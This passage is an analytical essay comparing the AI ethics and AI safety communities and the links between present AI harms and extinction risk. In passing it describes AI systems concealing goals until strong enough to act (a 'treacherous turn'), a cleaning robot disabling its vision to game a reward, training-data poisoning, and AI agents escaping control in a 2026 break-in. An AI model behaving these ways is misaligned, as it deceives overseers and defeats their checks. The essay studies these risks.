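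*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests that the two communities may tolerate different amounts of scientific uncertainty, and may disagree about how probable a danger has to be before it justifies far-reaching action. They may even disagree about which data and arguments are admissible. Someone who insists on measured harm will reject most of Häggström's case, while someone who fears extinction will reply that waiting to measure the harm would leave nobody alive to act. Stix and Maas are probably right that this difference may be hard to resolve.

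Possible deception is a more practical reason for separate methods. If an AI system had goals that its developers would not accept, it might hide them until it was strong enough to act, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". A good test result could then mean that the system is safe, or that it has recognised the test. People who audit hiring software seldom have this problem, because even badly biased software does not normally behave better when an auditor is watching.

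The contrast is less sharp in the published research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. The vocabularies differ largely as expected. "Injustice" and "recourse" are typical of the ethics papers, while the safety papers discuss catastrophic risks and "backdoor" attacks, which plant hidden triggers in a model. Ethics researchers propose participatory methods, which give affected people a say, and safety researchers propose ways to trace the computations inside a model.

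But the risks that safety papers discuss most often are fairly mundane. They include poor modelling choices, unreliable benchmarks and overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it performs badly on new data. Researchers can study all of these by experimenting on existing systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields address. One is the lack of explanations for what AI systems do. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants one that helps to monitor and control the model.

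The wording of the two sets of abstracts has also become more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence. AI safety also has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected many of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. A different list might have made the field look less technical. Even so, a boundary between the fields based on method alone is hard to defend, because much of AI safety is experimental.

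### Ng's remark about Mars

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is the best-known version of the argument from evidence. He used it in a 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, to explain why he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil". He granted that people on Mars might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

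He did not object to thinking ahead in general. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that when he repeated the remark about Mars at a conference the following year, he also predicted that advanced robots would take people's jobs. He could see how existing technology would lead to unemployment, but said he saw no path from the software of 2015 to software that turned against people.

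By 2026 part of that path was visible. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the July attack on Hugging Face as the first cyberattack that AI "conceived, designed, and executed". In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), Ng calls the attack a matter of "engineering problems to be solved" and credits OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously. His description implies that people can work productively on AI agents that escape their developers' control, so the comparison with Mars no longer fits them.

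Ng still dismisses extinction as "much more science fiction than science" in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, and accuses companies of promoting the fear to gain publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to restrict their competitors. He now says companies exaggerate the fear of job loss too, although it was his own main worry in 2015.

Ng also compares AI to aviation, where engineers made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. This describes well how to deal with a break-in, but it assumes that people survive each failure and learn from it. The method would not work for a system that took control permanently, or one that behaved well until it could do so. Ng could answer that nobody has seen such a system, and his remark about Mars still has some force in that case. Stix and Maas asked in 2021 whether failures in existing AI are small-scale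 previews of later ones or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. After July 2026, the first view looks more plausible for agents that break rules to finish a task than for systems that conceal their goals for years.

### Counting the people helped

Researchers who agreed about all the evidence could still choose different fields for moral reasons. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two such reasons: a special obligation to people alive today, and a duty to help the worst off first. The main moral argument for long-term work is about expected value. For two projects that cost the same, this means comparing the number of people each could affect multiplied by the change in probability it brings.

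Suppose a flawed AI system affects 10 million people, and one project would spare 0.01% of them, or 1,000 people, from harm. A second project would slightly reduce the risk of human extinction. The table shows what it would achieve under different assumptions. All the numbers are invented except the world's population, which is roughly 8 billion.

| Project | People counted | Change in probability | Expected number helped |
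|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the flawed system | 10 million users | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 8 billion living people | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 1 trillion future people | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| Reduce extinction risk | 8 billion living people | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |

If the extinction project lowers the risk by one in 100 million, the ranking depends on how much weight future people get. Someone who counts only living people should fix the flawed system, because that saves 1,000 people rather than 80 in expectation, while someone who gives full weight to a trillion future people should choose the extinction project. But if the project lowers the risk by one in a million, it saves 8,000 living people in expectation, so even someone who counts only the living should choose it. For that person, the two projects are equal at one in 8 million.

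Nobody knows how to measure that probability, and forecasts of the total risk do not supply it. According to NDTV Profit, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Even if he is right, a single project might remove almost none of that risk. If 10,000 projects together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each lowers it by an average of one in a million. If they lower it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the average falls to one in 100 million, and anyone who counts only living people should go back to the flawed system. A project could even raise the risk, for instance if research meant to make AI safer helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

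The table also counts sparing someone harm as equal to saving a life. If the harm is a tenth as bad as dying, fixing the flawed system is equivalent to saving 100 lives, close to the 80 in the second row. A wrongful refusal of a loan is presumably less bad than that, and years in prison might be worse. Some people will also prefer a project that almost certainly helps 1,000 people to one that will very probably make no difference. Expected value calculations don't account for that preference, which many thoughtful people consider a defect.

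### Future people and the worst off

The two camps are divided most deeply over how much the trillions of people who might live in the future should count. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now a fierce critic of the movement, objects that for longtermists the deaths of 8 billion people would be bad, but "much worse would be the nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people". Torres concludes that longtermists have a reason to neglect or even harm people alive today.

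Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that it is hard to hold ordinary views about climate change without caring about future people, since most of its victims have not been born yet. This is a fair reply to anyone who gives future people no weight. It does not settle whether extinction would wrong the people it prevented from existing, because the victims of climate change will exist and suffer. A person can care a great deal about the welfare of later generations and still deny that failing to create them wrongs anybody. On that view, the table should leave out the trillion but keep the 8 billion.

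Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who work on AI risk mostly expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial, so their concern doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future people. Brennan argues that anyone who believes AI might cause human extinction in 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This seems right about many people's motives. But the argument is about the size of the risk, and the table depends on how much one project reduces it. Someone could accept that the risk is high and still doubt that a particular project helps.

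Large funders with longtermist sympathies do not fully act on the reasoning in the third row either. According to Brennan, funders such as Open Philanthropy take a "portfolio" approach, supporting some charities for people alive now and others mainly for future people. Good opportunities to reduce extinction risk may run out, and after that, more money would do more good elsewhere.

A different objection is that the worst off should have priority. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect people who hold this view to study AI's implications for global fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. The view gives more weight to helping a poor defendant whom an algorithm misjudges than to helping a comfortable person by the same amount. That is a good reason for an individual to choose near-term work. As an argument about the whole field, it is incomplete, because extinction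 would also kill the worst off, and they would probably have the least protection against smaller disasters. Someone who gives them priority still needs to know the probability of such disasters, which has not been measured, before ranking the projects.

### Suspicion of the ideas behind AGI

Torres and Gebru also object on political grounds. In a 2024 paper they attacked the ideas that, in their view, motivate the effort to build AGI. They call these ideas TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, whose supporters want to use technology to enhance human beings. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the argument on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century and say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes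 remain widespread among people trying to build it. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to oppose merging the fields. Joint conferences and statements would lend legitimacy to people whose aims the ethics side rejects, and might make it harder to criticise them. Many safety researchers oppose the companies, but that would not remove the objection. Torres thinks effective altruists and effective accelerationists disagree about the risks of AI but have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

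Brennan agrees that the movements share some assumptions, such as the belief that AI will be among the most important technologies in history, and thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held all seven. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both belong to the supposed bundle, yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most important practical question.

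An idea's history also does not determine whether it is true. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the link to eugenics, an advanced AI system might still escape human control. The history is more relevant to trust, because people who suspect a movement of ranking some lives above others have good reason not to let it set priorities for a shared field.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on this history. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications but cannot appropriately test an undefined system like "AGI" for safety. Häggström, writing from the long-term side, similarly thinks the treacherous turn is becoming a serious obstacle to evaluating the most advanced models, and he says nobody has presented a convincing plan for alignment. Gebru and Torres conclude that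 people should question whether to build AGI at all, and Häggström reports that many safety researchers now want to slow AI development. They distrust the tests for different reasons, but their views on testing are a poor basis for separating the fields.

Other critics worry more about what happens to activists who adopt the language of safety than about where the ideas came from. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares them to reformers of the American justice system who, unable to challenge state violence as a whole, could only ask for fairer searches and arrests. Critics of AI might likewise end up running technical audits when they wanted to challenge the industry's use of people's data and labour. This danger is real, but it also exists within AI ethics, where researchers can spend years improving a measure of fairness for a system that perhaps nobody should use.

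Some people reject the idea of a split because they think the two groups never belonged together. In a 2023 post carried by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The AAAI's 2008 panel and Horvitz's Stanford programme are some evidence against her view, since both covered near-term and long-term concerns. But AI researchers ran them, and many people in AI ethics come from law or the social sciences and don't share that history.

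People can distrust longtermism without dismissing long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns for accountability, say they take risks on every timescale seriously but object to building governance on extreme positions about superintelligence. A group with this view could work on some long-term risks and still decline to join a movement organised around AGI.

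### The worry about dilution

Safety researchers have their own reasons to resist a merger. Suppose AI might kill everyone within a decade and few people know how to prevent it. In a joint field that also covers bias, copyright and energy use, work on preventing extinction may get only a small share of the money and talent. A broad definition of safety would also let a company report progress when its chatbot insults fewer users, even if it has learned nothing about controlling a much more capable system.

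The meaning of "safety" has become less clear. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a safety researcher recalls talking to someone who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Mundane risks dominate the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed, as someone worried about dilution would expect. This does not prove that dilution has happened, because techniques for making ordinary models reliable may help with dangerous ones, and the figures do not show whether work on catastrophic risks has shrunk.

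It is hard to find safety researchers who say publicly that ethics work gets in their way. Häggström expected to find the two camps equally accusing each other of stealing attention, a charge known as the distraction argument. He found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. On the safety side, he cites little more than an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and a comparison by Hinton, who called superhuman AI a more serious threat than discrimination but said that discrimination needs to be "confronted urgently". Häggström's sympathies may have influenced his search, and people may be blunter in private when they divide a budget. Still, this evidence suggests that the dilution worry is mainly a reason for separate budgets and precise names, since few safety researchers seem to want ethics research to stop.

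### Division of labour and mutual dismissal

Specialisation is probably the best reason for treating the two as separate fields. Researchers who study predictive policing need to know about police records, discrimination law and the neighbourhoods concerned, while those who study whether a model conceals its reasoning need to know how to train models and examine their internal workings. Few people have time to learn both well. Separate journals and conferences can also help maintain standards, because a reviewer who can spot a bad fairness measure may miss an error in an experiment on deception.

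Variety in research priorities also protects against mistakes. Nobody knows when much more advanced AI will arrive or how much good a given safety project will do. If every researcher followed the same best guess and it was wrong, some problem would get almost no attention. Researchers with different priorities cover more of the possibilities, even if each is convinced that the others have chosen badly.

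These reasons for separating the fields don't require contempt for either one. In 2015 Ng mostly explained why he did not work on dangerous AI, which is compatible with other people working on it. In 2026 he called it "ridiculous" for a business to say that it could wipe out humanity, and attributed such statements to commercial motives. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, has dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as quoted by Häggström. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the opposite insult, in which people treat AI ethics as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. If Whittaker is right, safety researchers are wasting their time and should find other work, but showing that would require examining the arguments for the risk. The benefits of specialisation don't support her view, because they depend on both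 groups doing something worthwhile.

Even a friendly division of labour has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it "compartmentalized coexistence" when the two groups attend the same meetings and divide up the topics but avoid discussing their disagreements. Problems that involve both fields can then go unstudied, and one group may spend years rediscovering what the other already knows. Benchmarks are an obvious example, since both fields now worry that they are unreliable. Ethics researchers mostly want to know whether a test reveals unfair treatment, while safety researchers mostly want to know whether it reveals a dangerous ability. If a model has already seen the answers during training, both groups have the same problem, and either can tell the other without first settling its views on future generations.

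## How present problems and later risks are connected

Unreliable benchmarks are a fairly small example of a problem both fields share. Researchers have claimed four broader connections. The same technical faults may appear in today's systems and in much more powerful ones. Present harm may make other catastrophes more likely, or add up to a catastrophe by itself. The rules for current AI may shape how people govern later AI. Some of these connections are much better supported than others.

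### Badly specified goals

Social media companies use AI to choose which posts people see, and they often set it to maximise something easy to measure, such as the time users spend on the site. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how such a system favours emotionally charged posts, often ones that arouse anger, because these keep people on the site. The companies presumably didn't want angrier users, but they hadn't set the system to avoid making people angry.

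In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, from 2003, engineers tell a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips. Like the ranking system, it pursues a badly chosen goal, but the ranking system can only change the order of posts.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) encouraged researchers to study this kind of failure without waiting for superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish (a side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It has to tell rubbish from a lost phone,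 and it can't ask a person every time (scalable oversight). While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits learned in an office could also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

Side effects show how hard these problems are even for a cleaning robot. The designers could deduct points for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything the robot might damage. A more general solution is to penalise any change to the office, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between its current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. But then the robot also loses points when people change the office, which gives it a reason to stop them from moving the chairs.

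A better penalty compares the future that follows from the robot's plan with the future that would follow if the robot did nothing, so the robot isn't penalised for what other people do. "Doing nothing" is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, measured by how precisely the robot can control its surroundings. But on that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, since the robot can either press it or leave it alone. A good solution would help the owners of ordinary robots, and the engineers in the paperclip story needed one too.

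In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the safety researcher Krakovna (2018) gives two more examples of shared problems, interpretability (finding out how a system arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a system fail). Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research on a related weakness in a system that recommends drug doses, in which adding 8% of faulty data during training could change the doses of half the patients by more than 75%. Hospitals have a reason to prevent this, and so does anyone who fears that somebody might tamper with the training of a far more powerful system.

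Interpretability research may already have moved from one field to the other. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that researchers first developed interpretable models with social risks in mind, and that later work on models' internal mechanisms addresses existential risks.

These methods may not carry over to more advanced AI, because some of them depend on how engineers build systems today. In the 1890s, more than a hundred thousand horses worked in New York, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. Better street cleaning would have been worthwhile, but it would not have prepared the city for car accidents. Even if the technology stays much the same, a more capable system might defeat the methods. If a cleaning robot switches off its vision, its designers can find out by checking whether the floor is clean, but if a system hid its failures well enough,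 nobody would know there was anything to fix.

Many present harms also have little to do with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, fairness and economic effects, but treated accidents as a different kind of problem. The trouble with the Chicago police's algorithm came partly from how officers used it, which a better penalty for side effects would not have changed.

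The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that, where present problems and later risks overlap, they remain connected as AI advances. OpenAI's agents were far more capable than anything available in 2016, but greater ability did not by itself make them do what their developers intended.

### One path through a causal diagram

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose a less direct connection, which doesn't require AI to escape human control. They borrow the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor might not itself destroy humanity's prospects, but it makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the war could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

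Their diagram runs from current and near-term AI to six sources of existential risk, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Between them are things that AI affects, such as relations between states, cybersecurity and social media. One path runs from AI through social media to pandemics. Companies use AI to rank posts, which helps misleading posts spread. People who read them lose trust in health authorities and become less likely to wear masks, stay at home or get vaccinated, so a dangerous disease spreads further.

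Some evidence supports the first steps. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns, used features of Facebook's feed to assemble large groups of like-minded users and gradually made them more receptive to disinformation. False claims about COVID-19 and vaccines circulated widely on social media during the pandemic. But people spread rumours about vaccines long before ranking algorithms existed. The importance of this path depends on how many more people refused a vaccine because of the algorithms, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no estimate.

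The last step is the weakest. COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming close to ending civilisation. For misinformation to make the difference between survival and extinction, a disease would have to be deadly enough to threaten everyone and still leave many people doubting the danger. If a third of patients were dying, most people would probably stay at home whatever they had read. But mistrust could delay the response in the first few weeks, before the death rate was clear.

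The amount of added risk depends heavily on this step, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that could become an existential catastrophe, and that misinformation raises the chance of such a pandemic becoming one from 1% to 2%. Misinformation then adds one in 10,000 to the total risk, which is a lot for a problem that also does harm every day. If it raises the chance only from 1% to 1.01%, it adds one in a million.

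The diagram mostly leaves out AI's benefits, because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not set out to estimate AI's net effect. AI may help to develop treatments as well as to design pathogens. In cybersecurity, it assists both attackers and defenders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see persuasive reasons to think that attackers have the advantage, but say that experts still dispute this. An arrow from AI to a risk therefore means that AI could increase the risk in a particular way, not that the risk would be lower without AI.

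Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cautiously suggest that relations between states deserve particular attention, because tension between states could affect five of the six sources of risk, for example through an AI arms race or a nuclear war. In their diagram, surveillance of citizens has an arrow to only one source, a stable repressive regime. They acknowledge that counting arrows is a crude method, since one large effect can outweigh five small ones, and call any such deductions "speculative at best".

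### A catastrophe that builds up slowly

In that diagram, AI mostly makes other dangers worse, whereas Kasirzadeh thinks AI's own social harms could combine into an existential catastrophe. On her accumulative view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event, perhaps one that a healthier society would have survived, causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with what she calls the decisive view, in which the catastrophe is abrupt. Ord, for example, wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

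In the paperclip story, a single system does the damage, and each resource it gains helps it gain more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many systems each damage part of society, and the damage to one part makes the others more fragile. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance of its citizens, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. If those institutions also have to deal with mass unemployment, they will probably do it badly.

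She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

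Then a cyberattack using AI hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Because nobody knows which information to trust, governments struggle to restore order. Errors in AI systems that had seemed minor now spread through hospitals and communication networks. Countries occupied with their own crises fail to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

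Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential. After COVID-19, people reopened businesses and repaired supply chains. Her reply fully answers the objection only if something would prevent the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries, and the scenario ends before then.

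Kasirzadeh, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, counts an unrecoverable decline as an existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to use the term primarily for human extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate mean by it. By their definition, the MISTER scenario might not be an existential catastrophe even if civilisation never recovered.

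Another objection is that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as an advantage, because it makes her model more realistic than the paperclip story and encourages people to monitor society for warning signs. But to do this they have to know how much unemployment or mistrust is too much, and she leaves the question of how to set such thresholds to later research. Without thresholds, people who accept the model can interpret almost any bad news as a step towards collapse, while sceptics can reply that society has absorbed bad news before.

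She also says there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative view less plausible than the decisive one. That seems a fair reply to people who dismiss the accumulative view without examining it, but it doesn't make the two equally likely, and she hopes computer simulations will provide better evidence. Her argument is more convincing as an account of how present harms could leave society badly prepared for a disaster. That alone would be a good reason to reduce those harms, even if any collapse were temporary.

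### Rules and habits that last

Present decisions could also affect later risks in ways other than weakening society. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They conclude that people worried about advanced AI should take an interest in current issues. They also think people working on current issues could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who focus on the long term.

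Suppose a government requires companies to report when hiring software goes wrong. To enforce the law, it employs inspectors with the power to demand documents. If AI agents begin breaking into other companies' computers a few years later, the government will already have people who know how to investigate an AI company, and it may only need to extend their powers.

Bad habits formed now can also last. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ask how such governments will cope with more powerful technology. They also worry that companies or countries racing to develop AI will get used to cutting corners on safety, and will still do so when somebody builds AGI.

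The effect of a precedent is often hard to predict. In February 2021, the Australian government proposed a law that would make Facebook and Google pay for the news on their platforms. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before the parties reached an agreement. A later government might conclude from this that it can stand up to technology companies, or that doing so is not worth the trouble.

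Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives a demanding test for claims about lasting effects. It responds to the "wash out" objection that the effects of present actions fade over time. To meet the objection, an effect must be one that could easily have failed to happen, must be likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and must predictably make that future better or worse.

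A reporting law for hiring software can pass this test even though parliaments often amend laws. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument only requires the law to last until dangerous AI arrives. If that happens within ten years, the inspectors only have to be there for that long. If they then help to prevent extinction, the benefit lasts as long as humanity does. The argument from precedent is therefore stronger for people who expect advanced AI soon. If AGI is a century away, legislators will probably have rewritten the law several times before it matters.

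### The medium term and the Collingridge dilemma

The University of Cambridge essay on moving beyond "near-term" and "long-term" presents the question of when to try to shape a technology as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are difficult to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are obvious, it is often too late to change them.

According to the essay, researchers who focus on the present tend to react late. Concern about bias and privacy grew after widely reported failures, such as racial bias in software for parole decisions and data breaches in a collaboration between DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital. Researchers who prepare for human-level AI, by contrast, work with scenarios that are too abstract to offer much guidance on decisions today. The essay suggests a possible "sweet spot" 5 to 15 years ahead, where the effects are close enough to current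 trends for people to prepare but not yet entrenched.

The essay's examples include advanced language models that run fake online personas, and machine learning in critical infrastructure, where an accident could kill large numbers of people. Studying such possibilities requires both technical experts who know what systems may soon be able to do and people from the professions and communities those systems would affect. The essay says existing methods tend to favour either deep expertise or broad participation, and recommends finding ways to combine them.

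Other researchers define the medium term differently. Parson and his co-authors described the two ends of the range in their 2019 essay. Baum's 2020 paper on medium-term AI defined the middle as roughly whatever falls between near-term AI, which already exists or has a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI, which has at least human-level general intelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone's neglected quadrant also differs, because it includes the lasting effects of systems that people already use.

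Baum defines the medium term by what AI can do, while the Cambridge essay defines it by years from now. The two definitions fit together reasonably well if human-level AI is more than 15 years away. But Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, Baum's medium term may be almost over, while the essay's window, which opens five years from now, would begin in 2031 and include the systems it was meant to leave out. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can still use the window as intended.

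### Whether fixing human failings would be enough

Swoboda and colleagues describe what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, which they reconstruct from remarks in popular media. It holds that dealing with ordinary human failings might be enough, since so many risks depend on what people do with AI. By frailty they mean limits such as ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, including those of organisations. An engineer may neglect the quality of the training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may serve one group's interests. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom they quote, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

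The argument's premise is that AI can pose an existential risk only if people fail in some way, such as through careless design or poor regulation. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing these failings, which they already have good reasons to do because the failings cause plenty of harm without superintelligence. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about AGI or an AI takeover.

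Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations, but they reject the conclusion that people should therefore neglect takeover scenarios. A good reason to do one thing isn't a reason to neglect another. Anyone defending the conclusion would have to show that doing both takes too many resources. People may also need to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter. For example, an engineer who has never considered that a system might behave well only during tests will not see her confidence in a good test result as a failing.

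They also doubt that every existential risk from AI requires a human failing. Several groups of researchers might each act reasonably and still produce results that are dangerous in combination, and AI might do some of the research itself. A defender of the claim can reply that poor coordination and careless delegation are failings too. That reply has some merit, but if every bad outcome counts as a human failing by definition, the advice to reduce human failings is too vague to follow. Once the defender names specific failings, people may again need to study the scenarios in which those failings would be disastrous.

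Humanity may also get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system, in which case people could not learn from their failures as aircraft engineers did. And people may not be able to overcome their limits well enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun assess the risks so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt that people's judgement will improve in time, but it also counts against the takeover research, which depends on the same experts.

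### From a connection to a shared agenda

Connected problems may still need separate programmes. Kasirzadeh wants to unify the study of social and existential risks, but she recommends different safeguards for sudden and gradual catastrophes. She suggests central oversight of advanced AI, similar to the international controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against a sudden catastrophe. For gradual ones, she suggests a network of bodies that each monitor part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks governments could combine the two safeguards in a tiered framework, but the staff would still need different skills.

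Some measures address both present problems and later risks. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) makes ten recommendations that together cover short-term and long-term effects, beginning with investment in research on what AI systems can and can't do. Such research is useful to almost everyone in the debate, but a government with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much of it should look for discrimination and how much for dangerous abilities.

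Krakovna's article also contains an unintended argument against a single agenda. She thought the two kinds of work barely competed for money or talent. Donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were unlikely to fund safety work that had no bearing on advanced AI, so their money was not being diverted from present problems. Researchers who cared most about social justice tended to work on algorithmic bias, while those who cared most about the distant future tended to work on superintelligence. She thought the two did compete for media attention, and said she would be very happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether.

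She had found little competition between the two groups, and in 2018 this was a good reason for them to stop resenting each other. But it depended on the groups having separate donors and attracting different people. If they had merged their budgets, each grant for one kind of work would have left less money for the other, and they might have begun to compete.

Some connections are also too weak to affect anyone's priorities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram has an arrow directly from AI to environmental risk, because training AI systems uses energy and so causes carbon emissions. They cite an estimate that training a single language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits roughly 50 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so this is about six billionths of the total. Companies now train much larger models, but even one with 10,000 times the emissions would account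 for less than 0.01% of a year's emissions.

Suppose AI came to produce 1% of the world's emissions, and that climate change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which falls in proportion to emissions. Both numbers are invented. Eliminating all of AI's emissions would then reduce existential risk by one in 100,000. Ord estimates that unaligned AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century. If he is right, a programme that removed only 1% of that danger would reduce existential risk by one in 1,000, or a hundred times as much. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, the two reductions would be equal. There are better reasons to cut AI's emissions than the risk of extinction, such as the heatwaves and floods that a warmer climate makes worse.

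## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

In 2018 Krakovna thought that people working on present problems and people working on advanced AI competed for little besides media attention. That competition became fierce in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

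Many people in AI ethics responded with the distraction argument, the claim that discussing existential risk draws attention or resources away from the harm AI does today. Evidence can count for or against this causal claim, but people on both sides were confident of the answer long before anyone had run an experiment.

### The argument as critics make it

Within weeks of Hinton's departure, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. In June, *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the editors compared the doomsday warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies attract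 investment and weakened the case for regulation.

Gebru made a similar charge that month at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights. She described the warnings as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and doubted the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. In October, Buolamwini said people who call hypothetical harms more important than existing ones divert money and legislators' attention from the existing ones.

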